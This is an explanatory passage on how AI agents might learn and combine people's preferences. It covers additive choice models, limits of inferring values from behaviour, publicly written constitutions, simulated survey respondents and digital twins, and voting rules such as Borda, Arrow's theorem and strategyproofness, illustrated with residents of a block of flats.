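Response times also provide information, and collecting them requires no extra work from the person. Kim and colleagues analysed 22,451 answers from 1,727 Moral Machine visitors in the United States. People took longer when the model predicted that they were almost equally likely to choose either outcome. A quick answer may therefore mean that the person strongly prefers one option, although researchers can't tell a confident website visitor from a careless one.

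### Do people really add up points?

A model that adds up weighted features assumes that how much each feature matters doesn't depend on the others, and that every extra unit counts as much as the last. The kidney interviews suggest that many people don't reason this way. Interviewers gave 20 people in the United States three pairs of patients each, described by six features, and asked them to explain their choices as they made them.

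Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise departed from simple adding. The researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and some participants counted waiting time only once it reached five years. One participant saw little moral difference between one child losing a parent and two. Two others thought child dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Several ignored small differences, and some of them then based their decision on a single prominent feature.

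A fixed weight for each year of waiting can't represent a five-year threshold. It makes going from one year to three count as much as going from four to six, although only the second change would matter to someone with that threshold.

One reply to this criticism is that many interview participants, given five descriptions of ways to decide, chose weighting the features as the closest to their own, though the researchers doubt that these self-reports are very informative. Another is that designers can add a threshold to an additive model as a feature of its own, such as "has waited at least five years". But each addition gives the model another weight to estimate from scarce answers. Ten features form 45 possible pairs, so a model that allowed every pair to interact would need 55 weights instead of ten. The researchers propose a compromise that follows a person's rules where she has clear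 ones and uses weights where those rules don't decide the case.

A model can also predict choices well without copying how people reach them, but the researchers respond that accurate predictions may not be enough to earn people's trust in moral decisions. One participant worried about AI systems because "they don't have my thought process". The interviews included only three comparisons per person, so they couldn't measure how often an additive model would be wrong. An additive model with one or two thresholds is probably good enough for heating schedules, because a resident who disagrees with it can adjust the thermostat, but a patient who is passed over for a kidney because of a modelling error has no similar way to correct it.

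### Can choices alone show what a person values?

Even a model that predicted every choice correctly could be wrong about what the person values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. They explain this behaviour with a reward function, which scores actions by what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both from the behaviour alone.

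They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Suppose the student turns his radiator down every evening in January. Perhaps he wants to save money and acts sensibly. He could also want to spend as much as possible and be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he might want nothing and turn the dial out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching him for longer can't rule any of them out.

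Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these explanations by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A realistic account of the student has to describe his particular biases, which makes it long, while "he wants to do whatever he does" adds almost nothing to a description of his behaviour. The explanation that reverses both his wants and his rationality is about as simple as the realistic one. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, because someone could design one in which the realistic account is the shortest.

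Random utility models avoid the problem by assuming that people choose what they value, apart from random errors. That works badly when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. If the retired man always underestimates what a warm evening adds to the gas bill, a Bradley-Terry model will give too low a weight to cost. It will then predict his choices well but understate how much he cares about money.

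One reply is that an agent may not need to separate values from mistakes. If its task is to vote as the retired man would, an accurate prediction is enough, errors included. This is reasonable for familiar decisions, but less convincing if he would be upset to see the bill, or if the agent must act in a situation where his usual mistake would no longer occur.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone can't establish them. They note that people regularly judge one another irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind. Other researchers have built specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and estimated them together with a person's preferences.

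Asking the retired man for his reasons helps in the same way. What he writes is also behaviour, so the proof applies to it too, and an agent that relies on it is assuming that people usually mean what they say. Most people would accept that assumption, but would find it harder to agree on which of his choices are mistakes. If the landlord's software decides this, it could override the man's real preference for a warm flat by classing it as a bias.

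## Can general surveys, agreed principles or simulated people fill the gaps?

The modelling methods described so far all need at least a few answers about the task itself. Where there are none, a designer can fall back on general surveys of people's values, principles from a public consultation for an AI system to apply everywhere, or a language model's guesses about what people would say if asked.

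### From survey answers to actions

Suppose the agent in the block of flats knows nothing about the residents' views on couriers, but all nine have filled in a general questionnaire about their values. In the scoring method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, the questionnaire supplies the weight a resident gives each value, but not her ratings of how well opening the door serves each one. The agent has to get those ratings elsewhere. It also has to assume that the weights still hold at the front door at six in the morning, and that the resident would choose the option with the highest score.

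In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether what people say about themselves helps predict what they do. They recruited 1,052 adults in the United States. Each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants also played five economic games for real money, such as one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, varying amounts of information about each person and had it predict their answers and choices.

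The survey and interview answers improved predictions of people's other survey answers and personality traits, but not of their choices in the games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of game choices were off by 0.27 on average when it had only demographic facts such as age and gender, and by 0.29 when it had the surveys and interviews. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Some error was unavoidable, because participants' own choices differed by 0.21 on average when they played again two weeks later.

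The language model, rather than the surveys, may have caused this, because its predictions leaned too far towards whatever earned a player the most money. But the researchers also trained a smaller model on other participants' actual choices, so that it could learn how people's answers relate to their choices. Its error was 0.24 with the surveys and two-hour interviews, only slightly lower than the 0.25 with demographic facts alone. However, this model predicted nearly the same choice for everyone, so it wasn't a good test of what the answers contained. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

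Sharing money is very different from letting in a courier, but a resident who puts security first in a questionnaire is probably more likely to want the door shut. A general survey may therefore help the agent work out which residents will disagree about the door and whom to ask, though it is a poor basis for acting without asking.

### Principles written by the public

A designer can ask people to agree on rules instead of measuring each person's values. Anthropic trains chatbots on written rules using a method called Constitutional AI. A language model picks which of two replies better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its picks replace human judgments about which reply is less harmful. With a short list of principles, known as a constitution, the model can judge any pair of replies, including replies to questions that no human judge has seen.

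Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had members of the public write the constitution. They recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online tool that lets people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, and participants generally had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

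The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. Software sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote alike, one nearly twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 95 per cent support in the larger group and 60 per cent in the smaller one would have about 83 per cent support overall but score only 0.57. One with 86 per cent support in both groups would be only slightly more popular overall but score 0.74. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They reached that number at a score of about 0.72, then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions.

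*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes this process as a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the two groups' shares of support protects a minority that votes together, but not objectors who are spread across both groups. If one person in ten in each group opposes a rule, perhaps because they work nights, the rule still scores 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and an otherwise identical one on Anthropic's. About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard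 test.

The principles also had effects that participants could hardly have foreseen. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer. But on questions of political opinion, the public model declined more often. Huang and colleagues think the emphasis on objectivity probably explains both. It may also explain why the public model, although it was trained on the public's principles, matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Participants had voted for impartiality, but nobody had asked them which questions an impartial chatbot should answer, so that depended on how the model applied the word.

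The model has even more to decide when principles conflict. Huang and colleagues didn't say which principles should take priority, and they had no direct measure of how closely the model followed any of them. More specific principles would help. *C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles were enough to make a chatbot relatively harmless, while specific ones were better for steering the details of its behaviour. In the flats, every resident could vote for both "make visitors welcome" and "keep the building secure", and the two could still conflict over the courier. "Don't let couriers in before seven" would settle it, but to agree on that, the residents would have to answer the question on which the agent has no data.

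OpenAI asked people to judge particular replies to see whether they agreed with its existing principles, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on about 1,000 participants living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each prompt and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

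The participants agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with the model's rankings, which may not reflect the Spec alone. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation, that another model might rank the replies differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the rankings. Suppose two replies comply with the Spec equally well, but one is friendlier. If the model ranks the friendlier one higher because people usually prefer it, participants will agree with the ranking on a point that the Spec doesn't cover.

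OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes to the Spec. A researcher wrote some proposals after reading the responses, and a language model generated others, keeping those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The company adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask participants whether the new wording reflected what they had meant. Participants had also judged replies without weighing one principle against another, so their answers provide little evidence of what a model should do when principles conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

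Agreed principles are most useful where nearly everyone agrees and the cases are clear. The residents could forbid the agent from turning off anyone's heating in winter or telling callers who is at home, and it would never need to ask about either. They would still need to give it more specific answers about the decisions that divide them.

### Simulated people who add up to a population

Language models can also produce the missing answers. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2026), in *Prompts to Proxies*, built a system that generates simulated respondents and works out how much of the real population each should represent.

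The system starts from a survey that real people have answered and holds back 15 per cent of the questions for testing. A language model writes profiles of imaginary people from attributes such as race, political ideology and attitude to risk, then answers the survey as each of them would. The system measures how varied the answers are, then adds profiles in the subject areas that produce the most variety and others aimed at questions on which the imaginary people agree too much. In the main tests it could create up to 300 profiles.

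It then gives each imaginary person a weight, so that the weighted answers match the real results as closely as possible. Suppose 70 per cent of residents in a large building want the front door locked and 40 per cent want quiet hours. Of three imaginary residents, Ann wants both, Ben wants only the locked door, and Cat wants neither. Weights of 0.4 for Ann, 0.3 for Ben and 0.3 for Cat reproduce both results exactly. If only Ben favours a ban on early deliveries, the system predicts that 30 per cent of residents favour it.

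With 300 imaginary people and perhaps 80 questions, many sets of weights would fit about equally well. The system therefore looks for the weights that minimise

Σ (real share − simulated share)² + α × Σ |weight|

The left-hand sum covers every possible answer to the questions used for fitting. The right-hand sum is a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so a larger α leaves fewer imaginary people in the panel. Statisticians call this method the lasso.

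Wang and colleagues tested the system on 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, a nationally representative group of US adults whom the Pew Research Center surveys regularly. Each survey cost about $0.80 to simulate. On the held-back questions, the mean squared error was 0.014, compared with 0.026 and 0.029 for two simpler ways of creating the profiles. If the researchers averaged over the possible answers, as they did when fitting the weights, the predicted share for an answer was typically off by about 12 percentage points (the square root of 0.014 is about 0.12). That is often accurate enough to identify a large majority, but not to predict the result of a close vote.

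Much of the accuracy came from using real answers to weight the simulated people. When Wang and colleagues gave every simulated person the same weight in one of the surveys, the error rose from 0.010 to 0.025. The system is therefore better at extending a survey than at replacing one. If residents of a large building had answered 85 questions about how it should be run, the system could make a reasonable guess at the results for another 15, but it couldn't choose the weights if nobody had answered any questions.

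Answers on one topic can still help predict answers on another. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues fitted the weights to general attitudes and views on religion and ethics, then predicted answers about politics and culture in the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong. The system correctly predicted the most common answer to 47 to 64 per cent of the questions, compared with 43 per cent for a model that had more than thirty times as much training data. That model was slightly better at predicting the distribution of answers. The results are encouraging for estimating what a whole population thinks, but both sets of questions came from the same survey and neither measured what people do.

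The system's accuracy varied by place as well as by topic. On held-back questions from the World Values Survey, its error was 0.024 for Hong Kong, compared with about 0.015 for the United States and Britain. Where opinion in Hong Kong differed most from American opinion, the predictions leaned towards the American answers.

Simulated people can produce the right totals without resembling any real people. Wang and colleagues prove that if a panel of exact copies of real people can reproduce a population's answers, other panels can too. Ann, Ben and Cat match both totals but, like answers without names, don't show which opinions the real residents hold together.

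### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person and told to answer as that person would. It does the same job as a voter model, but nobody has to choose the features or fit the weights.

Park and colleagues' predictions of survey answers are some of the best evidence for twins. When the model had a person's interview and other survey answers, it matched that person's answers to 72.8 per cent of the questions from the General Social Survey. With demographic facts alone, it matched 60.4 per cent, barely better than the 59.3 per cent from always guessing the most common answer. People asked again two weeks later repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. A full interview may not be necessary. Using interviews alone, the model was right 69.4 per cent of the time with the whole transcript and 67.1 per cent with a random fifth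 of it, or about 24 minutes of conversation. Tests by other groups are especially valuable because four of the researchers have a financial interest in Simile, which develops such simulations, and another co-founded a similar company.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit. They used twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They then compared these people's answers with those of their twins on 164 measures across 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation.

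The accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The 500 answers helped only slightly more with predicting who would score higher than whom. The twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with about 0.15 for twins given only demographic facts.

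The two studies used different language models, which might account for some of the gap. But Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no overall improvement. The gap seems more likely to come from how closely the information given to the twins resembled what they had to predict. A question about religion or politics in the General Social Survey has a lot in common with the survey's other questions, even after the researchers remove near-duplicates. Peng and colleagues' new studies were less like the original questionnaires, and Park and colleagues' economic games were less like the interviews. An agent using a resident's life story to make a decision about couriers would also be working from information that doesn't closely resemble the decision.

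Twins also tend to be too alike. In Peng and colleagues' study, they varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 measures. Pew found the same problem when it tried to replace its own respondents. It made twins of people who had answered three surveys between January and April 2026, using between 3,398 and 6,700 people from each (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98 per cent of twins said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 per cent of real adults. None of the twins said that "honest" or "mentally sharp" described President Trump very well, while between a tenth and a quarter of real adults gave that answer to questions of this kind.

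The twins also missed changes of opinion. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026), their approval of Trump was 46 per cent in both January and April, while the real figure fell from 37 to 34 per cent. The twins of Democrats were close to the real results, but the twins of Republicans were up to 19 points too favourable. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) describes the twins across the whole project as especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults.

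For an agent that acts for a group, a false consensus may be worse than a wrong average. If five residents want the front door locked all day and four want it open until evening, their simulated twins might vote nine to none for locking it. The agent would then have no reason to look for a compromise or ask the residents themselves.

### Why a match with known answers proves little about a new task

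A twin's accuracy can sound impressive when researchers divide it by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. On Park and colleagues' figures, 72.8 divided by 79.5 gives 92 per cent, but always guessing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same measure without any information about individuals. Even this method would be unavailable for a new task if the most common answer were unknown.

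Twins can also do well on familiar questions because the results were in the language model's training data. Peng and colleagues tested for the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but did not reproduce it in a new one. A designer who had run only the classic experiment might have concluded that the twins had the same bias as people.

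Polling questions show a similar pattern. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested twins for the polling firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in the answer. One system came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Trump, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pew Research Center's twins were further off on Trump's approval, so twins can be inaccurate even on heavily polled questions. Success on one set of questions also doesn't reliably predict success on the next. In Pew's *Appendix B* (2026), twins based on GPT-5.1 and twins based on Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same survey but came close to the real results on different questions.

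Training a model on real surveys can bring its predictions closer to the known results. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a simulator whose predicted survey results were close to the real ones. On average, changing about 6 per cent of the predicted answers would have made them match. But the test questions came from the same families of surveys as the training data, so the result is good evidence that the simulator can predict answers to other questions from those surveys, but much weaker evidence that it can predict what people would want an agent to do at their front door.

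The agent has to ask some real residents about couriers to find out whether its simulated residents are right. It could try out its questions on the simulated residents first, so that it doesn't waste real residents' time on confusing ones. It could also use the simulated answers as a starting estimate and correct it with real answers, much as the hierarchical model of Kim and colleagues starts from a group average.

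The lack of variety would cause trouble here too. Suppose the night nurse's few answers should move the estimate of her preferences halfway from the group average to what those answers suggest. In Park and colleagues' simulations from demographic facts, survey answers had only 70 per cent of the real spread. A model that treated this as the true spread would weight the group average about twice as heavily as it should relative to her answers, so the estimate would move only a third of the way. With simulations based on surveys and interviews, which had 87 per cent of the real spread, it would move about 43 per cent of the way.

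## Which rule should turn many preferences into one decision?

Suppose all nine residents in the block of flats have honestly ranked three heating schedules, so the agent has no shortage of data on this decision. Schedule A is the coolest and cheapest, C is the warmest and most expensive, and B is in between. Four residents rank them A, B, C. Three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A. The agent still needs an aggregation rule to choose a schedule, and common rules produce different winners.

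### Counting first choices, points or contests

The plurality rule picks the option with the most first choices. A has four, B has three and C has two, so A wins, even though five of the nine residents rank it last. Those five split their first choices between B and C, and plurality doesn't count the rest of their rankings.

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With three options, a resident's first choice gets 2 points, her second gets 1 and her last gets 0. A gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, B gets (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 12, and C gets (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7, so B wins. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours options that most people find acceptable over options that divide them. Critics object that it can favour a bland option over a distinctive one.

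A third approach compares the options two at a time. B beats A by five votes to four and C by seven to two, while C beats A by five to four. An option that beats every other option, as B does, is called a Condorcet winner. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many of these contests they win, which puts B first and A last, but it treats a 5–4 win the same as a 9–0 win.

Borda's result can also depend on how many similar options are on the list. Suppose the software offers two near-copies of A, which start the heating one and two minutes later, and everyone ranks the copies just below A. A first choice is now worth 4 points, and A beats B by 26 points to 22. Copeland still picks B, which beats A and each copy by five votes to four. Under plurality, copies can take votes from the original. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an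 Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately and its supporters split evenly between them, the Indian restaurant wins with 48 per cent. Conitzer and colleagues add that chatbots may often produce near-identical replies, so this problem matters more for AI systems than for restaurants.

### Strong and weak preferences

Rankings don't show how much people care. Suppose the four residents who prefer A could barely afford the other schedules, and have utilities of 1, 0.1 and 0 for A, B and C. The others would like only a little more warmth. The three who prefer B have utilities of 0.8, 1 and 0.9, and the two who prefer C have 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The utilitarian sum adds up everyone's utilities and picks the option with the highest total. A gets 8.0, B gets 5.2 and C gets 4.7, so A wins.

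Now suppose the four would hardly notice the extra cost of B, while the other five would be miserable under A. The utilities are 1, 0.9 and 0 for the four, 0, 1 and 0.5 for the three, and 0, 0.9 and 1 for the two. The totals are 4 for A, 8.4 for B and 3.5 for C, so B wins. Every resident has the same ranking as before, so a rule that uses only rankings can't pick the schedule with the highest total in both cases, except by chance.

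Two other rules use utilities. The Nash product multiplies everyone's utilities together and picks the option with the largest result. Maximin picks the option that gives the worst-off person the most. Both agree with the sum in the two cases above, but all three rules disagree if the residents, with the same rankings again, rate the schedules out of ten as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
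| Each of the four who prefer A | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Each of the three who prefer B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Each of the two who prefer C | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sum of all nine ratings | **47** | 45 | 38 |
| Product of all nine ratings | 40,000 | **1,458,000** | 409,600 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 3 | **4** |

The sum favours the option with the largest total, however unevenly people share it. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) point out in *Intuitions of Compromise* that it can also give a small group with strong opinions a lot of influence. Under the product, raising one resident's rating from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 5 to 10, so the rule favours options that leave nobody with very little. Maximin considers only the worst-off person. It picks C here although seven of the nine residents prefer B, and it would still pick C however highly those seven rated B.

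### Which compromise do people prefer?

Moore and colleagues tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to the sum or the product. They asked US adults, recruited through Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small paid tasks), to read about three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people and choose the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waits or journeys for medical appointments, made visits cheaper or added years of life. In one scenario, one proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two $101 each, while another would save all three groups $51 each. The first proposal has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201).

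Each of the four conditions had 102 participants, who gave 216 answers in total to scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. People who saw only the numbers chose the product's proposal 54 per cent of the time and the sum's 17 per cent, while random guessing would give 33 per cent for each. People who also saw a bar chart in which the sum's choice covered the largest area chose the product's proposal 76 per cent of the time and the sum's 12 per cent.

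Many participants probably found the numbers hard to follow without charts. When both rules favoured the same proposal, people without charts chose it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 64 to 76 per cent in the three conditions with charts.

This is good evidence that people dislike the sum's answer when it leaves one group with almost nothing, but weaker evidence for the product in particular. In the $51 scenario, maximin also favours the equal proposal, so someone who only wanted to avoid leaving a group with $1 would give the same answer. However, Moore and colleagues also compared the product with maximin and with a version of the sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. People preferred the product's results to those of either alternative, although the researchers doubt that anyone was mentally calculating products. The participants were all American and had nothing at stake.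 The four residents who want schedule A would have to give something up, so they might be less willing to compromise.

The choice between the sum and the product may not often matter. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data and found that the rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5 per cent) from Value Kaleidoscope, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas, and in 89 of 12,600 cases (about 0.7 per cent) from the Moral Machine. They describe these figures as rough because the rate of disagreement depends heavily on the form of the numbers.

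### Is one person's ten the same as another's?

All three utility rules assume something about how different people's ratings compare. Suppose the four residents who prefer A rate generously, and the agent corrects for this by halving their ratings to 5, 3 and 2. The totals become 27 for A, 33 for B and 30 for C, so the sum rule switches from A to B. Maximin switches from C to B. The product rule still picks B, because halving four people's ratings divides every schedule's product by 16.

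The product depends instead on where each person's scale starts. If the three residents who prefer B added nine points to each of their ratings, the sum would still pick A by the same margin. But A would overtake B on the product, because their low opinion of A would count less heavily against it.

The coin-toss method of measuring utility compares differences only within one person's scale, so it doesn't solve this. Moore and colleagues note that comparisons between groups are hard to justify, though the economist John Harsanyi argued that they are necessary. A designer could score everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1, but this assumes that the heating matters equally to everybody. If the night nurse barely notices the temperature and the retired man suffers in the cold, equal scales hide a difference that the agent needs to know about.

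Refusing to compare people at all seems worse. Almost anyone would agree that a night without heating harms the retired man more than a few extra pence on the gas bill harms his neighbour. An agent can reasonably act on large differences like this one. It has less reason to act on a lead of 47 to 45 in the table, because a small change in how people use the scale could reverse it.

### When majorities go round in a circle

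Comparing options two at a time doesn't always produce a winner. Suppose only three residents vote, and they rank the schedules A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a majority cycle, and it can happen even though each resident's ranking is consistent. Whichever schedule the agent picks, two residents would rather have a different one. If the agent holds a vote between two schedules and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. Starting with A against B leads to C winning, while starting with B against C leads to A winning.

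A maximal lottery deals with a cycle by choosing at random. It sets the probabilities so that, on average, no other option or lottery would beat it in majority contests. In the three-person cycle, each schedule gets a probability of one third. An option that beats every rival gets a probability of 1, as B does with the original nine residents.

Larger cycles can make other rules disagree completely. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, four of 23 voters rank the options A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Borda picks C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, picks A. Ranked pairs, which here drops the narrowest of the three majorities, picks B. The maximal lottery would choose A with probability 3/11, B with probability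 7/11, and C, the Borda winner, with probability only 1/11.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid all problems of this kind. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters. Conitzer and colleagues set out his conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
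- It always returns a complete collective ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how each person ranks those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, one person's preference for any option over another becomes the group's preference, whatever everyone else wants.

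Majority voting on pairs fails the second condition when there is a cycle. Borda fails the fourth. Suppose the four residents who rank A first move C from last place to second, and the three who rank B first move C from second place to last. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, and five residents still prefer B to A. But A has now overtaken B, with 11 points to 8.

One defence of this is that C's position is evidence of how strongly people feel. Someone who ranks C between A and B may see a bigger gap between A and B than someone who ranks the two next to each other. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* gives a weaker version of the fourth condition, which lets the number of options between A and B count as well. Borda meets this version. But the evidence depends on which options are on the list, which gives power to whoever writes the list, as in the example with near-copies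 of A.

Rules can still work in some cases despite the theorem. The original nine residents' majority votes produce a clear ranking of B, C, A. If there are only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule based on rankings has to relax the fourth condition to avoid giving one person or a small group control. That still leaves many reasonable rules.

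### Ways round the theorem

One way around Arrow's theorem is to limit the first condition to preferences that people are likely to have. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line, such as from cool to warm, and each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The nine residents' rankings are single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, single-peaked rankings never produce a majority cycle, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Here that favourite is B, the fifth of the nine first choices when they are lined up from A to C. The rankings in the three-person cycle aren't single-peaked on any line, because each schedule is somebody's last choice, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

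This works well for a single question about temperature. It may fail if the schedules also differ in when the heating comes on, because an early, cool schedule and a late, warm one have no obvious order.

A second way is to add up everyone's utilities. The collective order of A and B then depends only on people's utilities for A and B, and there are never any cycles. But the designer has to compare utilities across people.

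A third option is to use a lottery, which drops the requirement for a definite ranking. This is easier to accept for some decisions than for others. If the agent chooses a heating schedule every day, a lottery means that residents roughly take turns, but if a wake clashes with a children's party, one family loses on a coin toss.

The agent could also avoid some collective decisions by letting each resident control her own radiator. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that even this can conflict with what everyone wants if people care about each other's private choices. In the version in Stanford's chapter, a prude would most like nobody to read a book, but would rather read it himself than have a less prudish acquaintance read it. The acquaintance would most like the prude to read it and would least like it to go unread. If each decides for himself, the prude refuses the book and the acquaintance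 reads it, although both would prefer the prude to read it. This is unlikely to cause much trouble with radiators, but it could be more serious for decisions about visitors, because residents often care whom their neighbours let in.

### Misreporting preferences

So far the residents have answered honestly, but they may do better by lying. Under plurality, the two who prefer C could vote for B instead, and B, which they prefer to A, would beat A by five votes to four.

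Lying can also backfire. Suppose the four residents who prefer A try to stop B from winning under Borda by ranking it last. A and B would then have 8 points each and C would have 11, so the four would get their least favourite schedule. But a lie would work in the 23-voter example. C beats B there by 25 points to 24, so if two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A moved C to last place, B would win. Ratings are easier to exaggerate. In the table of ratings, any one of the three residents who prefer B could make it beat A by 48 to 47 by raising her rating of B from 5 to 8.

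The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that this problem is very general. Suppose a rule accepts every possible combination of rankings, always picks exactly one winner without using chance, and could pick any of at least three options. Then either one voter is a dictator, or someone can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting.

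The theorem doesn't show how often these situations arise or whether people will notice them. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that people may have less incentive to lie if they don't know the others' preferences or which rule the system uses, but they warn against relying on this ignorance. Nine neighbours who meet on the stairs probably know a lot about one another's preferences.

There are ways around this theorem, as there are around Arrow's. For example, the agent could pick a resident at random and follow her first choice. Residents would gain nothing by lying, because a resident's answer matters only if the agent picks her, and then she gets the option she named. But the agent would often choose a poor option. With the second set of utilities, it would choose A with probability 4/9, B with probability 3/9 and C with probability 2/9. The average total would be about 5.4, compared with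 8.4 for always choosing B.

Single-peaked preferences allow a better solution. Suppose the residents' ideal temperatures are 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. The average is 20.1 degrees, but if the agent used it, the student, who wants 18, could lower it to 19.2 by claiming to want 10. The median is 20 degrees, and the same lie wouldn't change it. He could move the median only by claiming to want more than 20 degrees, which would move it further from 18. The median is therefore strategyproof, but it ignores how strongly people feel, so the retired man gets 20 degrees whether 22 is a mild preference or a medical need.

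### Strategyproof learning from feedback

An agent that learns from pairwise comparisons faces the same problem, because people can choose their answers to influence the final policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate each person's weights on different features and then choose a policy for the whole group. One of its examples can be adapted to the block of flats. Suppose one resident cares only about heating the common room and another only about heating the laundry. Plan 1 gives them a utility of 0.5 each, while plan 2 gives the first resident 0.75 and the second nothing. If both answer honestly, the agent chooses plan 1, which has the higher total. But if the first resident answers as if she disliked a warm laundry as much as she likes a warm common room, the agent chooses plan 2, so she gains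 0.25 and her neighbour loses 0.5.

The damage can be much greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with one existing method, a single dishonest person can reduce the group's welfare almost to zero in the worst case. She does this by exaggerating how much she cares about a feature that matters to nobody, including her.

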